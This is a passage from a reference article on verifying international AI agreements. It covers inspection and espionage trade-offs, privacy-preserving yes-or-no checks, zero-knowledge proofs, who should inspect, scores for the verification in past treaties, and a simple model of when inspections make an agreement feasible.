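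Inspections could also expose training methods. Under a ceiling on computing, better methods are the main remaining way to get ahead, so a leak would give a rival that advantage. Satellites can already find the largest data centres, but a declaration would add smaller sites, and inspections might show which sites do military work. A rival could use that information to choose targets for sabotage or attack.

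Daley adds that a monitor could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing and where its bottlenecks are. The problem is worst when one cluster serves commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how mixing civilian and military uses affects cooperation. Daley illustrates their argument with a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, in a building that may hold unrelated trade secrets.

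Companies, like governments, can block inspections. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because it feared for its trade secrets. The paper suggests limiting visits to randomly chosen chips or racks, where inspectors would check only whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements, and *How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before technical limits do.

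### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues in an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, that the parts of AI verification interact, so improving one can worsen another. If inspectors get better software for analysing the data they receive, for example, they can detect more violations, but they can also infer more about everything else. They might learn how often a laboratory runs experiments from a series of harmless-looking reports, and when its next model is due by combining those reports with satellite images, power use, hiring and publications.

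The inspected country has to consider what a rival could infer from its data now, and later with stronger AI if the data is stored. It therefore restricts the data it supplies, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand stricter verification, which needs more access. That increases the fear of espionage, and the cycle repeats.

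Daley draws this warning from nuclear history but has no case in which the whole cycle has been completed. The argument's first step is plausible under the models above. Better analysis makes detection more likely for a given amount of data, but it also reduces the amount of data a country can safely share. Whether an agreement becomes easier or harder depends on which effect is larger.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitoring systems should separate the evidence about compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says this has not been shown to work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

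### Checks that answer yes or no

The sensor at the missile factory is an early example of such a filter. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes another detector developed for the same treaty, which distinguished types of missile by the neutrons they emitted. The paper also points out that no comparable physical measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will be harmful. Whether a training run exceeded a limit is easier to determine, because that depends on the computation and not on its consequences.

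Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic than Daley that such checks can detect violations without disclosing secrets. A human inspector remembers what they saw, but both sides can read a program in advance and confirm that it will output only the agreed result. The inspected side runs the program on its secret data, and the other side receives the result with proof that the right program processed the right data. The inspecting side may also need to keep its tests secret, because a developer who knew exactly what they were could train a model to pass them.

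A yes-or-no result reveals very little by itself. If inspectors run 300 checks a year and each has a 1% chance of failing, the results contain about 24 bits of information, as much as three typed characters. A model with a trillion weights stored at eight bits each contains eight trillion bits. (Both figures were calculated for this reference.) The parties would still have to fix the questions in advance, since an inspector free to ask anything could extract a secret one answer at a time. They would also have to limit the information that accompanies the answers, such as descriptions of each workload, because Daley's concern applies to that information.

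Some of these checks already exist. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated one in which each party's data stayed hidden from the others. They used the kind of technology found in confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that isolates a computation from the machine's owner. Harack thinks this approach could work at scale today for commercial models, but would not trust it to protect state secrets against a determined great power.

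Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, tested a related method by running a language model inside secure hardware to answer questions about private documents. Because the model could still reveal the documents in its answers, they also trained it to resist leaking and added a program to check its output. They report negligible leakage, but their design requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and does not cover attacks that exploit physical traces such as power use. China would have little reason to trust an American chip under this design.

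Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a manufacturer. They prove mathematically that a statement is true and reveal nothing else about the data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists systems that prove that a particular model produced an output, that each step of a training run followed the declared procedure, or that a finished model has a claimed property. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof of the last kind, in which the developer commits to the weights and proves, without revealing them, that the model reaches a stated score on test sequences. The auditor still sees the model's architecture, and cannot tell from the score how much computing the developer used or whether the developer has another model.

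The main obstacle to using cryptographic methods is speed. Duddu and He cite overheads of hundreds of seconds per token for running a model privately with these methods. Even at 100 seconds per token, a 300-token answer would take more than eight hours. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that researchers have demonstrated zero-knowledge proofs on small models, but the overhead for the largest models is orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. None of the four vendors it examined sells a zero-knowledge proof product.

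Cankaya therefore treats these proofs as a fallback and relies on the hashes and repeated random samples described earlier. The design assumes a malicious inspector wants to steal weights, code and training data. The inspecting country would receive only the hashes and a verdict in a format agreed beforehand, and each side would use its own chips. Cankaya thinks the equipment should add less than 10% to the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

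The design is still a working draft. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of it, says that many pieces need extensive work and that training may be harder to check than inference. Repeating part of a large training run could occupy the whole data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a processor that would encrypt and authenticate the data from an AI chip and erase its secrets if someone broke in. It also describes a scheme that would require chosen signatories to approve a training run cryptographically before it started, and reports that no prototype of that scheme exists.

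All these checks work only on computers that a country has declared. Finding hidden ones still depends on intelligence work and visits to suspicious sites, because there is no agreed program to run.

### Who inspects, and how closely

The choice of inspector also affects how much a rival learns. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that would report only whether a state complied. It would have to be impartial and safe from infiltration. The CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq shows why a state might doubt that infiltration could be prevented.

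The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms-control agreements. In April 2026, about 60 people spent two days studying it for lessons about AI. *Who Watches?*, by a team including Chennery and Rakhmatulla, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements.

| | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | 61 | 38 |
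| Parties inspect each other | 95% | 53% |
| An organisation inspects | 5% | 47% |

Organisations carried out nine of the 13 challenge verifications but only 21% of all the mechanisms. The sample is small, but it suggests that states prefer an outsider when the inspection amounts to an accusation. Chennery and colleagues also found that organisations tended to get access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other looked more closely at particular items. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this, since a rival who may examine one missile learns less than one who may walk around the base.

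Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used the same 99 mechanisms in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, though they count 33 treaties instead of 31. They found that organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. All ten clauses forbidding interference with satellites and other national intelligence methods were in bilateral treaties.

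One proposal would create a new inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty, with continuous remote monitoring and visits after anomalies. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, because states have not invoked challenge inspections against violators that a great power protects. This would help with states' reluctance to accuse each other, but every false alarm would open a site to inspectors. Inspectors could also leak what they learn. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so a company could easily hire an inspector who had seen its rivals' methods.

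In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features, including the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, and whether inspections happen automatically.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| Missile treaty of 1987 | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.8 |
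| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Treaties on high-risk weapons scored 14 points higher on average than treaties on low-risk ones, but the ban on biological weapons scored near the bottom. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain such exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. Most of the highest-scoring treaties were between Washington and Moscow, which had similar reasons and abilities to demand inspections of each other.

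The scores depend on weights that the team chose, and they measure how much verification a treaty provides, not how often it would catch cheating. The database contains only concluded agreements. It omits negotiations that failed because inspections would have revealed too much, so it probably makes intrusive inspection look more acceptable than it is.

### One agreement that fits and one that does not

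The running example can include the loss of secrets. Suppose that inspections with a detection probability *p* expose secrets worth *sp*/(1 − *p*) to each country, where *s* measures how sensitive the inspected sites are. The loss is small at first but rises steeply as *p* approaches 1, because catching the last few cheats requires looking almost everywhere. The formula and the values of *s* are assumptions made for this reference.

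A country bears the cost whether it complies or cheats, so the deterrence threshold stays the same. But the agreement is worth less, and a country joins only if

*C* − *sp*/(1 − *p*) ≥ *R*.

With Gan's *C* of 2.5 and *R* of 1.0, no false alarms and an *s* of 1, a country accepts inspections up to a detection probability of 60%. If the payoff from undetected cheating, *T*, is 3.2, deterrence requires a detection probability of 32%, and the agreement is then worth 2.03 to each country, about twice as much as a race. If *T* is 6, deterrence requires 70%. The exposed secrets would then reduce the agreement's value by 2.33, to 0.17, so both countries would rather race.

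Suppose yes-or-no checks reduce *s* to 0.25. The countries then accept up to 86%.

| Payoff from undetected cheating (*T*) | Detection needed | Ordinary inspections (*s* = 1) | Yes-or-no checks (*s* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 32% | Feasible | Feasible |
| 6 | 70% | Not feasible | Feasible |
| 20 | 92% | Not feasible | Not feasible |

An agreement is feasible only if *s* is at most (*C* − *R*)²/(*T* − *C*). For a *T* of 20, *s* would have to fall below about 0.13.

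False alarms narrow the range by raising the minimum needed for deterrence and lowering the maximum the countries will accept. If each country has a 10% chance of a false accusation and *T* is 3.2, the minimum is 39% and the maximum is 55%. The largest *T* for which any agreement works drops from 4.75 to about 4.0.

Countries may also differ in how much they have to hide. In the earlier case, the stronger country expects 65% of strategic control and the weaker one 35%. Suppose *s* is 4 for the stronger country, which has the better models, and 1 for the weaker. Without false alarms, the stronger country accepts a detection probability of up to 30% and the weaker one up to 57%. Identical inspections fail because deterring the weaker country takes 48%, which is more than the stronger country accepts. Unequal inspections could work, since 9% is enough to deter the stronger country, but the weaker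 one would have to accept much closer inspection than its rival.
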